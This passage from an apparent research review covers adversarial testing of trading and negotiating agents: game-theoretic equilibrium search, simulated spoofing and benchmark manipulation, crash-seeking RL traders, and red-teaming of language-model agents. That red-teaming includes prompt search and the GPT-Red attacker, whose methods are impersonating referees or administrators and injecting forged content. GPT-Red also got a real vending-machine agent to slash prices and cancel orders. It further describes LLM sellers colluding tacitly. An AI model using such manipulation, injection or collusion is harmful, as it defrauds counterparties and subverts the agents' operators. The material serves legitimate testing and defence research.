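3. Train a new strategy against that mixture by reinforcement learning, so that it comes close to a best response.
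4. Add the new strategy, simulate the missing combinations and repeat.

The search usually stops when a new strategy gains little or when computing time runs out. The opponent mixture determines where the search goes:

| Opponents during training | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The current equilibrium | Targets the current solution, but may produce strategies that work only against it |
| The latest strategy only | Can go round in circles |
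| All strategies so far, equally | Covers many opponents, including weak ones |
| An equilibrium with a minimum share for every strategy | Stops new strategies from forgetting old opponents |
| An approximate equilibrium | Reduces overfitting to the exact solution |

In rock-paper-scissors, a search that starts with rock and trains against the latest strategy finds paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never stops. If it trains against the equilibrium of the strategies found so far, it also finds paper and then scissors. Once it has all three, the equilibrium is an equal mixture, which no new strategy can beat.

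In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2023) tested approximate equilibria, which they obtained by stopping the solver once regret fell below a threshold. On a small version of poker, using these equilibria lowered regret in the full game faster than using the other mixtures they tried. The approximate equilibria also tended to have lower regret in the full game than the table's exact equilibria, which probably explains the improvement.

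Comparisons like this depend on the measure used. In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) suggest judging a set of strategies by the lowest full-game regret that any mixture of them achieves. This measures how close the search came to an equilibrium, whether harmless or harmful.

### Spoofing in a simulated market

Spoofing means placing large orders with no intention of trading, to give a false impression of demand. The United States outlawed it in 2010. Wang and Wellman (2017) asked in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* whether spoofing would still work after traders had adapted to it. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the work in a longer paper with the same main title.

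In their market, 28 or 65 traders buy and sell one security over 10,000 time steps. Its underlying value fluctuates around 100,000. Each trader sees only a noisy estimate of this value and has private reasons to want more or fewer units. The researchers combined the two numbers of traders with three sizes of shock to the value and three levels of noise, which makes 18 markets.

The traders choose among eleven strategies. Seven set prices from the trader's own estimate and ignore the order book, which is the public list of open orders. The other four learn from the book, using recent orders to estimate f(P), the chance that an order at price P will trade. A buyer then picks the price P that maximizes (value − P) × f(P).

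From step 1,000, the spoofer keeps an order to buy 200 units just below the best genuine bid. It moves the order instantly whenever that bid changes, so the order never trades. Learning traders count the unfilled units as rejected bids and conclude that buyers have to offer more. Suppose a buyer values a unit at 100 and expects a bid of 98 to succeed 40% of the time and a bid of 99 to succeed 70% of the time. The expected gains are 0.8 and 0.7, so the buyer bids 98. If spoof orders at 98 lower the buyer's estimate for that bid to 30%, the expected gain from bidding 98 falls to 0.6 and the buyer bids 99.

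The researchers first added the spoofer without letting the traders change strategy. Prices rose in every market with learners. In the 28-trader markets, the learners lost 184 on average and the other traders gained 19. Spoofing added little profit. An agent that bought a unit, spoofed and then sold made 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 when it waited instead of spoofing.

They then solved the games again with the spoofer present. The table shows the traders' total gains in four of the 28-trader markets, with the share of learners in brackets. Some markets have several equilibria. The highest possible gain is about 18,389.

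| Shocks and noise | Without a spoofer | With a spoofer |
|---|---|---|
| Small shocks, low noise | 18,246 (98%); 18,198 (88%) | 18,076 (78%) |
| Medium shocks, low noise | 17,947 (58%); 16,693 (0%) | 16,774 (0%) |
| Medium shocks, medium noise | 17,927 (43%); 17,923 (62%); 16,726 (0%) | 17,883 (34%); 17,517 (24%); 16,796 (0%) |
| Large shocks, high noise | 18,253 (87%) | 17,999 (97%) |

Manipulation generally survives in equilibrium. Without a spoofer, 16 of the 18 markets had at least one equilibrium in which some traders learned from the order book. With a spoofer, the number fell to 14. The order book remains useful enough that many traders keep reading it, so a spoofer still has traders to mislead. In a later test, an agent that was free to choose whether to spoof always did so when the whole order book was visible.

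Spoofing usually reduced the traders' total gains, often by about 1%. The loss was about 5% in the 65-trader market with large shocks and medium noise, while gains rose slightly in two 65-trader markets with high noise. But in the market with medium shocks and low noise, total gains differ by 7% between the two equilibria without a spoofer. In the worse one, which like "both sell" involves no manipulation, every trader ignores the order book, and none would gain by being the only one to read it.

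In that market, the estimated harm from spoofing also depends on whether the search found every equilibrium. With a spoofer, it found only the equilibrium without learners. Spoofing reduces the traders' gains by 6.5% if the better equilibrium really disappears, but the loss may be much smaller if the search merely missed it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that further equilibria are possible, because they couldn't search every combination.

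The spoofer's instant reactions are unrealistic. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm to other traders in markets with high liquidity. In later work, researchers train traders to manipulate instead of giving them a fixed rule.

### Finding the worst equilibrium

Standard solvers look for low regret, so they can stop before they find a harmful equilibrium. In the bond example, the best response to holding is to hold. If PSRO starts with "hold", it therefore stops immediately with zero regret and never adds "sell" to the payoff table.

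Even with both strategies in the table, the equilibrium a solver finds can depend on where it starts. A common solver, replicator dynamics, repeatedly increases the share of strategies that earn more than average. It ends with everyone holding if it starts with 60% holding, and with everyone selling if it starts with 40% holding. Analysts therefore run it from many starting points, but this can miss an equilibrium that few of them lead to. If selling paid more only when fewer than 5% held, 20 random starts would miss the harmful equilibrium 36% of the time.

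A solver's design can also exclude some equilibria. *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (2023) describes a game with an equilibrium whose total payoff is 2, and shows that solvers that must treat players and strategies symmetrically can find only another equilibrium, with a payoff close to zero. In a different game, the same restriction could prevent them from finding the harmful equilibrium.

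Much of the evidence for PSRO comes from two-player games such as poker, Hex and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, so it doesn't matter which one the solver finds. It can matter in markets, where all the traders can lose at once.

Finding the worst case is a separate problem:

maximise harm(σ), subject to regret(σ) ≤ ε

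*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) defines the closely related task of computing the lowest total welfare of any equilibrium. The choice of ε, the allowed regret, can matter a great deal. In an example from *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026), raising it from 0 to 0.1 raises welfare from 0.4 to 1.0. A small ε could presumably also admit outcomes much worse than any exact equilibrium.

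A tester could also search in the opposite order. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) ranks joint strategies by welfare, then checks whether threats of punishment could stop each player from deviating. Ranking by harm instead would turn this into a search for bad equilibria, though it might miss the worst one because the original method isn't guaranteed to find the best. Alternatively, the tester could change what PSRO rewards. Wellman and colleagues report that training strategies on objectives other than their own payoff can steer the search towards equilibria with chosen properties. The tester would still have to use ordinary self-interested training to check that no agent could gain by deviating from the harmful outcome.

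Overlooking an equilibrium can make a fix look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tested a market that hides the best price on each side of the order book to make spoofing harder. With large shocks and low noise, they found one equilibrium in which the agent never spoofs and another in which it always does. The other traders gain about 41,600 in the first and 41,200 in the second. An exchange that found only the first might conclude that hiding the best prices prevents spoofing.

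### Agents that don't settle

Real agents may never reach an equilibrium because they make mistakes, copy each other and keep changing their strategies. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2 adapted to their opponents but did not consistently reach equilibrium, though current models may behave differently.

One reply is that agents who adapt will still tend to leave outcomes with high regret, so low regret is at least a rough sign that an outcome can last. Another is to study how agents adapt. In the bond market, half of all possible starting shares lead to everyone selling, which gives some indication of how easily the market could reach that outcome. A method called α-Rank models populations that imitate successful strategies and occasionally try others. It ranks strategies by how much of the time they prevail, so it can handle behaviour that keeps cycling.

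These replies don't cover harm done before the system reaches equilibrium. If a shock lowers the share of holders from 60% to 45%, prices may collapse during the sales that follow, even if a central bank later stops the selling. An analysis of the final equilibrium would leave out that loss.

Regret also measures only what a player could gain by switching alone. Two traders who are both selling could raise their payoffs from 1 to 4 each by agreeing to hold. In a market of 100 traders, about half would have to switch together. The harmful equilibrium is therefore easier to escape if the agents can make credible agreements.

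### Missing strategies

An equilibrium of the table may not be an equilibrium of the real game, because the table may omit strategies. Suppose the bond traders have a third option, buying at a discount what others sell, which pays 2 against a seller. "Both sell" then has a regret of 1 and is no longer an equilibrium. Omitting a strategy can also make a market look safer than it is. If betting on a price fall paid 5 against a holder, "both hold" would not be an equilibrium either.

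Wang and Wellman call limited strategy coverage the most important weakness of their spoofing study. The later paper added two kinds of learning trader. One ignores orders at a chosen price level, where spoof orders are likely, and the other adjusts its final price by a random amount. The second generally did better than the original learners, with or without spoofing, so the original table had omitted a strategy that traders would have wanted to use.

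PSRO partly answers this objection because it searches for profitable strategies that nobody thought of. But reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so failing to find a better strategy doesn't prove that none exists. The Go programs, for example, held up against one adversary and then lost to the next.

### Language models as strategies

*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) argues that language models are too opaque for researchers to solve games between language-model agents by analysis alone, so researchers have to run repeated experiments. A strategy in the payoff table would then be a particular model with a particular prompt and settings. Each combination needs many runs because the outputs vary.

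The number of strategies grows quickly. Three models with ten prompts each make 30 strategies, which ten interchangeable agents could combine in about 636 million ways. Reducing the game to four players would still leave 148,800 combinations. A small change in a prompt may also create a new strategy, and replacing a model makes its part of the table outdated.

Language models can also write the strategies. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses them in a variant of PSRO to generate strategies as readable program code. This could help a tester who has found a harmful equilibrium, because the code would show which rule makes each agent keep selling. With a trained neural network, the tester would need further experiments to learn this.

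## Adversarial traders in market simulators

A tester can put one learning trader into a detailed simulation of an exchange and reward it for exploiting or disrupting the market, rather than comparing a list of trading rules. The strategies the trader finds depend mostly on the reward and on how the simulated market responds to its orders.

### The simulated exchange

The exchange keeps an order book. An incoming order trades with the best-priced offer on the other side, and the oldest offer goes first if prices are equal. Most other participants are background traders that follow fixed rules. Noise traders buy or sell at random, value traders compare the price with an estimate of what the asset is worth, and momentum traders follow recent price moves. Market makers post offers to buy and sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. A typical set-up, from *Market Making Strategies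 with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has 100 noise traders, 10 value traders, 10 momentum traders and 50 investors who trade only with market makers, in a two-hour session.

*ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) presented a market simulator for tens of thousands of traders. Each trader sends timestamped messages to the exchange, and the user can set a different delay for every pair of participants. Delays matter because a faster trader can react to a price change before the others' orders arrive.

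A later version, ABIDES-Gym, added a single learning trader. With several learners, one might see the market after another has acted and learn to exploit information it shouldn't have. *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) solves this by pausing the whole market and collecting every learner's observations before any of them acts. Among other successors, *JAX-LOB* (2023) runs the order book on graphics processors for speed, and *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) feeds recorded orders into the market alongside the simulated traders for realism.

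A generative model can produce new orders that react to an adversary, which recorded orders can't do. *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) trained a 524-million-parameter model on orders for more than 9,000 US stocks. The model predicts the next order much as a language model predicts the next word. Each "word" combines the order's type, side, price, size and timing, which gives 2 × 2 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 16,384 possibilities. A simulator executes the predicted order and feeds the new market state back into the model.

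The distribution of simulated returns was close to that of real returns. Over ten-second intervals, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.013, compared with 0.039 for an older statistical model. The older model reproduced the spread between the best buying and selling prices slightly better.

### The training loop

The adversary trains by reinforcement learning over many simulated sessions. At each step, it usually observes recent prices, some order book data and its own position, then places an order and receives a reward.

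Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, describes a simple version. The trader can buy, sell or hold, and its investment can be zero, half or all of its capital. It can't borrow shares to bet on a fall. The basic reward is

reward = (eR − c|e − e′|) / σ − penalty

where e is the share of capital invested, e′ is that share one step earlier, R is the next return, c is the cost of trading and σ is recent volatility. The penalty applies to whatever the trader still holds during a crash.

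Changing the reward produces other kinds of trader. A bonus for following recent price moves produces a herd-follower, and a bonus for frequent trading produces a rough imitation of a manipulator. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) trains traders with such bonuses. The frequent-trading bonus is a weak definition of manipulation because a trader can earn it without misleading anyone.

### Profit and instability

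When an adversarial trader is rewarded for profit, the search finds strategies that somebody would want to use. If the reward instead measures instability, such as volatility, lost liquidity or the depth of a crash, the search can find ways to damage the market that would cost the trader more than anyone would spend.

Suppose a share trades at $100, and every 1,000 shares sold or bought move the price by $1. The adversary owns 20,000 shares, sells some of them, and later buys them back. After its sale, trend followers sell another 3,000 shares. If the price is then below $94, value investors buy until it is back at $94 before the adversary can buy.

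If the adversary sells 3,000 shares, it receives an average of $98.50 per share. The trend followers push the price down to $94, and the adversary buys back at an average of $95.50, for a profit of $9,000. No other amount earns more. If it sells all 20,000 shares, it receives an average of $90, and the price falls to $77. Value investors then bring the price back up to $94, and the adversary's own buying pushes it to $114. The adversary pays an average of $104 and loses $280,000.

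| Shares sold | Lowest price | Trading profit | Profit with an outside bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $94 | $9,000 | $129,000 |
| 13,000 | $84 | −$91,000 | $229,000 |
| 20,000 | $77 | −$280,000 | $180,000 |

An adversary rewarded for profit sells 3,000 shares, while one rewarded for the depth of the crash sells all 20,000 that its position limit allows. The second would sell more if it could, so the limit largely determines how bad the crash is.

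The last column adds a contract that pays the adversary $20,000 for every dollar the price falls, measured at its lowest point. The most profitable sale is now 13,000 shares, so a search that rewards profit finds a 16% crash. Such a search can therefore miss serious attacks if the simulation leaves out what the attacker owns elsewhere. A tester who doesn't know about such contracts can instead search for the deepest crash the adversary can cause without losing more than a set amount. With a limit of $40,000, the adversary can sell 10,000 shares, and the price falls to $87.

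### Manipulating a benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an interest rate, that contracts use to calculate payments. One of the best known was LIBOR, which was based on banks' own reports, and several parties were convicted of manipulating it. Many newer benchmarks are based on actual trades. Distorting them requires real trading, but this may still be worthwhile for someone with a large enough contract.

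Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market with ten background traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the average price of all trades in a session, weighted by volume. Each order was for one unit, and no trader could hold more than 10 units or owe more than 10. The manipulator's payoff was

total payoff = trading gains + ψ × benchmark

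where ψ, the size of its outside contract, was 40 or −40. The contract was thus four times as large as the biggest position it could take in the market. If the manipulator overpaid by 500 on each of ten purchases, it would lose 5,000, but a rise of 125 in the benchmark would cover the loss. The asset's average value was 100,000, so that is a rise of about 0.1%.

This first manipulator set prices without learning. Like the background traders, it started from its own valuation and a random margin, but it then shifted the price in the direction that helped its contract. The researchers used the payoff-table method to find equilibria, with five strategies for each kind of trader and at least 50,000 simulations per combination. In every market they tested, the manipulator chose to manipulate. It shifted its prices by 2,500, the second-largest shift available.

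The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more from the contract. The background traders also gained, because the manipulator traded with them at prices that were bad for itself. They therefore had no reason to prevent the manipulation. The total gains from trading fell because some units went to traders who valued them less. Whoever held the other side of the contract bore much of the cost. A tester who measured harm only by the payoffs of those trading in the market would have concluded that manipulation helped them.

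*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning to a simulated market where the background traders followed simple rules. The manipulators lost money in the market but gained significantly more from the benchmark, and total gains from trading fell.

### Manipulation as a by-product of profit

Researchers have trained simulated manipulators since at least 2015, when *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard) used reinforcement learning to study manipulation, with spoofing as a leading example. Later results suggest that a learner can discover manipulation without a special reward for it. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which a profit-seeking trader discovered spoofing on its own when other traders used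 the order book. The paper also studies pump-and-dump schemes, in which an agent could learn to move prices by writing messages. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that learning algorithms in simulated markets learned to collude and manipulate prices for profit, which can reduce liquidity.

Traders trained directly to destabilise a market seem to be much rarer in published work. There is more evidence on the related question of what happens when more of the ordinary traders learn.

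### A growing share of learning traders

Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated ten US stocks with one, two or five learning traders. The learners' combined wealth was 1%, 5% or 10% of the stock's market value. The researchers compared them with rational traders who know exactly how prices form. These are the approximate average returns per period:

| Number of traders and combined wealth | Rational traders | Learning traders |
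|---|---|---|
| One, 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| One, 10% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Five, 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Five, 10% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

Gufler and colleagues emphasise that learners disturb each other. While training, each one makes random trades to see what works, and these trades move the prices that the others learn from. In their breakdown, however, this adds only about 1.0 percentage point to the 3.0-point gap between rational and learning traders in the last row. The difficulty of finding the best strategy, even after the other learners have stopped experimenting, adds another 2.9 points. Imperfect opponents are easier to profit from, which reduces the gap by 0.9 points.

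This experiment is weaker evidence of danger than the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The survey cites it as showing higher volatility, thinner liquidity and slower recovery as the number of learners grows. According to Gufler and colleagues, learning traders made the market more liquid and efficient, but by less than rational traders would have, and the shortfall grew with the learners' number and wealth.

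Volatility may also be the wrong thing to measure. Aldridge models a cryptocurrency exchange where a formula sets prices, and each period's return is

return = β × (direction of the last return) + news

β is positive if most traders follow the last price move and negative if most trade against it. Changing the sign of β doesn't affect volatility or the frequency of large losses, but it changes how long falls last. If β is one standard deviation of the news, a fall follows a fall 84% of the time, and runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average. If β is minus one standard deviation, the figures are 16% and 1.2 periods. A reward based on volatility would be the same in both markets, so a tester who cares about recovery should reward long falls instead.

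Regulators could tell the markets apart by counting how often a return has the same sign as the one before. By Aldridge's formula, about 2,700 observations are enough for 95% confidence if β is a tenth of a standard deviation. Monitoring the herd-followers' losses wouldn't work, because each one sells as the price falls and soon leaves the market.

In this model, betting against the herd loses money on average, so profit-seeking traders either join it or stay out. With β at one standard deviation, the formulas imply that even a very large number of these traders would lengthen the average fall only from 6.3 periods to 7.3. Market makers can shorten falls by absorbing some of the herd's orders. But they all leave at once when the capital following the herd passes a threshold, and return only when it has dropped well below that. For example, if they leave at $100 million and can absorb $30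 million, they return at $70 million. These are mathematical results for an idealised market, so they don't predict how long a real crash would last.

*FinEvo* (2026) simulates a market where successful strategies gain share. Large news shocks raised volatility in this market, and competition among the strategies then calmed it.

### Where the results break down

If background traders never learn, an adversary can repeat the same trick indefinitely. In the crash simulator *CrashGym* (2026), the market maker cuts the size of its offers by 86% to 94% at the moment of the shock, on a fixed schedule. An adversary trained there could learn to wait for that moment. To check for this, testers can freeze the adversary's strategy, retrain the other traders and measure the damage again. Cheridito and colleagues found that strategies for buying a large position, trained with a fixed price response,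 did poorly once market makers adapted to exploit their predictable orders. In a limited version of this check in 2019, benchmark manipulation still worked when the background traders could choose among five strategies in response.

Retraining may not settle, so one round isn't enough. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) continued retraining to twelve rounds in a market where half of one group of traders had adopted AI. All three runs that reused the same random shocks met the test for settling, but the paper does not treat this as proof that the runs had reached the best possible strategies.

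A second weakness is that the simulator's builder often chooses how far an order moves the price. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates up to 800 language-model traders, each with 300 shares at $100. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, and the value traders buy that many when the price is $97.50, a fall of 2.5%. The simulated fall was 2.6%. If the value traders bought only 40 shares a second for every dollar, the fall would be about twice as large.

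Each share sold also lowers the price by at least $0.0004 in this market, so selling all 120,000 in one second would lower it by at least $48. An adversary rewarded for the deepest crash would soon find this strategy, but the result is better evidence about the price formula than about any real market. Testers should repeat the search with different price responses and report how the damage changes.

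They can also compare the simulator with real data. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (Karpe and Fang, 2020) compares its simulator with a replay of recorded orders, and *Get Real* (2019) proposes general measures of realism. But a simulator can match ordinary trading and still respond wrongly to an attack. TradeFM (Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues) puts every order size above the 99th percentile into one category and does the same with the largest price falls, so it can't directly distinguish a bad day from a collapse. The paper lists stress testing as future work.

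Finally, a strategy may work in only one simulator. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books*, trained an ordinary trading strategy in a market model learned from historical data and report that it stayed profitable in the real market. Nobody can lawfully test a manipulative strategy in a real market, but researchers can train one in a simulator such as ABIDES, freeze it, and run it in a second simulator built on different principles, such as a generative model. If the damage disappears, the strategy probably exploited a quirk of the first simulator. Even if the damage remains, the two simulators may share a mistaken assumption, for instance about how quickly buyers return after a crash.

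## Learned opponents and prompt search against language-model agents

An adversary on a simulated exchange can only place orders, but one that faces a language-model agent can also send it messages. This makes the search space much larger, because any sentence is a possible move. Some researchers search for a better prompt for the adversary, and others train its weights.

### An opponent selected by profit

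In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested agents in four two-player games. The players alternate for up to ten turns, and on each turn a player can send a message, make a formal move such as an offer, or both. In ultimatum bargaining, the players split 100 units and each has a cost of 30, so a player's surplus is its share minus 30. If they agree on a split, their surpluses add up to 40; otherwise, both players get zero.

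The target is a fixed model with instructions to maximise its own payoff. The attacker is GPT-5.2, and the search improves its prompt:

1. Generate three variants of each attacker prompt in the pool.
2. Play several games with each variant against the target.
3. Keep the four variants with the highest average surplus and drop everything else, including the old prompts.
4. Repeat for five rounds and return the best variant.

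The search adapts an earlier method for getting models to break their safety rules, in which a second language model judged each attempt. Here the only feedback is the attacker's surplus, so nobody has to define an attack in advance. The search tries at most about 60 variants.

The researchers then played 20 new games against each target. The last column comes from a later test, in which the target had extra rules in its prompt:

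| Target | Attacker's surplus before search | Attacker's surplus after search | Target's surplus after search | Target's surplus with extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

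The search raised the attacker's surplus by 18.85 to 44.50. A surplus above 40 means that the target accepted a loss when it could have refused and got zero. At a surplus of 65, for example, the attacker took 95 units and left 5 for a target with a cost of 30.

GPT-5.2 made the same mistake, although its result is below 40 because it refused more deals than the other models. For each of the other five, the two surpluses add up to exactly 40, so they must have accepted a deal in every game. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which fits 13 deals in 20 games. It lost about 20 on average in those deals, more than MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-4.6 did.

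The attacker's surplus also rose against every model in the other three games:

- **Bilateral trade:** The attacker buys something worth 80 to it that costs the seller 40. Against GPT-OSS-120B it paid about 20 on average.
- **Shared project:** Each player values the project at 70, and it needs contributions of 100. GPT-OSS-120B paid for the whole project in every game.
- **Sealed-bid auction:** Both bidders value the item at 30. The smallest gain in the study was here, 6.00 against Qwen3-32B, but against GPT-OSS-120B the attacker won the item for less than 1 on average.

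Some of the tactics were ordinary hard bargaining, such as extreme opening offers, false deadlines and questions about the target's lowest acceptable price. Others were lies about the game itself, where the attacker posed as an official or as the software running the test, or misdescribed the scoring to make a bad offer look good.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied mainly on negotiation tactics and not on prompt injection, in which an outsider's text is disguised as an instruction that the agent should obey. But many of their printed examples look like prompt injection, and they don't report how much profit each tactic earned. The difference matters for defence because software that labels every message with its true sender would make it harder for an attacker to pose as the referee, but wouldn't stop the attacker from making up a deadline.

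### Rules learned from the losses

To repair the targets, Wang and colleagues picked out the most damaging games and had each target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They added the list to the target's prompt without changing its weights. Against the same attacker, every target's average surplus in ultimatum bargaining became positive (last column of the table), but stayed well below the 20 that an even split would give.

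A new search against the repaired target is a harder test. Wang and colleagues ran one and report, without figures, that most of the repaired targets held up against the re-optimised attacker, while a minority needed further rounds of repair. They call this evidence preliminary. As with the repaired Go programs, surviving one more search, here of about 60 prompts, is only modest evidence that the repair works.

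### Training the opponent's weights

A prompt search can only use skills the attacking model already has, but reinforcement learning can add new ones. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to bargain, with its economic gain as the reward. In new test cases, it extracted more than twice the surplus that GPT-5.4 and other much larger models did. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) applies similar training to negotiations with several buyers at once, where leading models tend to fixate on the bids they already have instead of exploring other buyers. The aim of both papers is to build better negotiators, but a tester could use such a model as an opponent.

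*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained on a much larger scale to search for prompt injections. In a typical exercise, the attacker can change one piece of outside content that the target will read, such as an email or a search result, and can test drafts on the target before submitting one. It earns a reward if the target does something forbidden, such as leaking private data. The target trains at the same time and earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

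In early trials with a single target, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks, much as the Go adversaries repeatedly used the ring attack. Training against many targets reduced this problem. When the researchers used nine frozen models as targets, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

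GPT-Red also attacked a real business, a vending machine that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It used forged details to pose as a trusted administrator, a tactic close to the impersonation in Wang and colleagues' games. This is unusually good evidence that a failure found in simulation can occur in the real world, though it comes from one small business.

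OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a later test modelled on a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. On held-out sets of harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks, and 89% on the best set. The 4% figure probably overstates GPT-5.6's robustness, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a fairer test.

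### Two sellers with one prompt

A prompt search can also cause harm that nobody intends. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) simulates a market with two sellers, both run by GPT-5.2. Each seller sees its own costs, sales and profits, but only its rival's prices. The sellers can't send messages, so any collusion has to be tacit, meaning they keep prices high without an agreement.

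Both sellers receive the same additional prompt, which is empty at first. Each round has four markets, and each seller makes 30 pricing decisions per market. After each round, another language model reads the records and rewrites the prompt to raise profits. It revises the prompt once for each seller in each market, for a total of 24 revisions over three rounds. Tian barred it from including specific prices or using the prompt to pass secrets between the sellers.

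The sellers already priced above the competitive level without the extra prompt, but their prices were unsteady. By the third round, prices were steadier and profits more evenly divided. The advice in the final prompt was to keep a stable discount to the rival's price, avoid identical prices, and back off quickly when sales dropped. The same behaviour appeared in four new markets with different demand.

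Total profit did not change significantly, but the sellers' profits moved closer, on average, to what each would earn under monopoly pricing. Suppose each seller would earn 10 under monopoly pricing. If they earn 14 and 4, the total is 18 and the average distance from 10 is 5. If they earn 9 each, the total is still 18, but the average distance is 1. This distance therefore measures coordination, not how much the sellers take from customers.

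The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak. The drop in distance from the start to the third round has a p-value of 0.03, but with several rounds and two measures to compare, one such result would not be very surprising by chance. The shared prompt also helps the sellers coordinate, even when it contains no secret messages. Real competitors might share a prompt if they bought their pricing agent from the same supplier, but independent firms normally wouldn't.

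### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Steady high prices don't prove collusion. In economics, a cartel lasts because its members punish anyone who undercuts them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for this punishment by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price once, and comparing the rival's next move in the two versions. Both versions use the same random seeds, so the cut should be the main difference between them.

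Suppose both sellers charge $10 and the test forces one to charge $9. If the rival next charges $9 in the copy but $10 in the original, its response is 1. A firm that only maximises its current profit would also partly match the cut, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44 in this market. Evidence of punishment therefore requires a response above that range, and the cut must also be unprofitable.

Tran and Yu trained language models with 0.6 billion parameters against different rivals. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its own price high, but not to punish price cuts. A model trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match the cuts. When each model played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned almost the full cartel profit. The first model's response to a 10% price cut was 0.00 and the second's was 1.00, a difference that would not show up in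 any measure of prices or profits. Even training against the undercutting rival made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine runs.

Of nine language-model pricing agents that had prompts but no such training, only GPT-5.2, the model in Tian's experiment, punished price cuts, with a response of 1.01. However, only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like outcomes. Tian didn't force any price cuts, so the optimised sellers may be enforcing high prices or following the same advice.

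Tran and Yu also found that reinforcement learning can miss profitable strategies. A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and paid off, but no language model learned to wage one, because the models rarely tried it. When the researchers forced price wars into the training, the models learned them, but mostly only for situations like the forced ones. Simpler learning programs that try every action found the price war, but slowly. A tester who trains a language model as an adversary can likewise miss a profitable attack that the model rarely tries.

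### Failures built into the market

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) chose two failures in advance instead of searching for them. They designed one market in which firms can undercut each other into bankruptcy, and another in which a single deceiver runs several seller accounts. Their results show how different models handle these two problems, but can't reveal kinds of failure the designers hadn't thought of.

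In the first market, five firms sell the same product for a simulated year, at a cost of $1 per unit. When every customer compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash (87%) went bankrupt across three runs, as did 10 of 15 run by GPT 5.4 (67%) and none of the 15 run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever the others did. This often helped, but when customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had this instruction.

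The market's rules contribute to these bankruptcies. Firms pay a daily tax of 5% on their cash, so a firm that starts with $500 and otherwise breaks even has only about $107 left after 30 days. A real firm could keep larger reserves and survive a longer price war.

In the second market, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers. The deceiver advertises poor cars as good ones, and when an account's reputation falls too low, replaces it with a new one. The deceiver took less than 5% of all revenue with three fraudulent accounts and, depending on the buyers' model, 10% to 17% with nine. Buyers bought fewer cars as fraud became more common, so honest sellers lost sales too.

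Karten and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to resist both problems. The training became harder as the model improved, with fewer firms instructed to hold their prices or more fraudulent accounts. The share of ordinary firms that survived alongside the trained ones rose from 0% to 68%. As a buyer, the model detected 92% of fraudulent listings, up from 88% before training.

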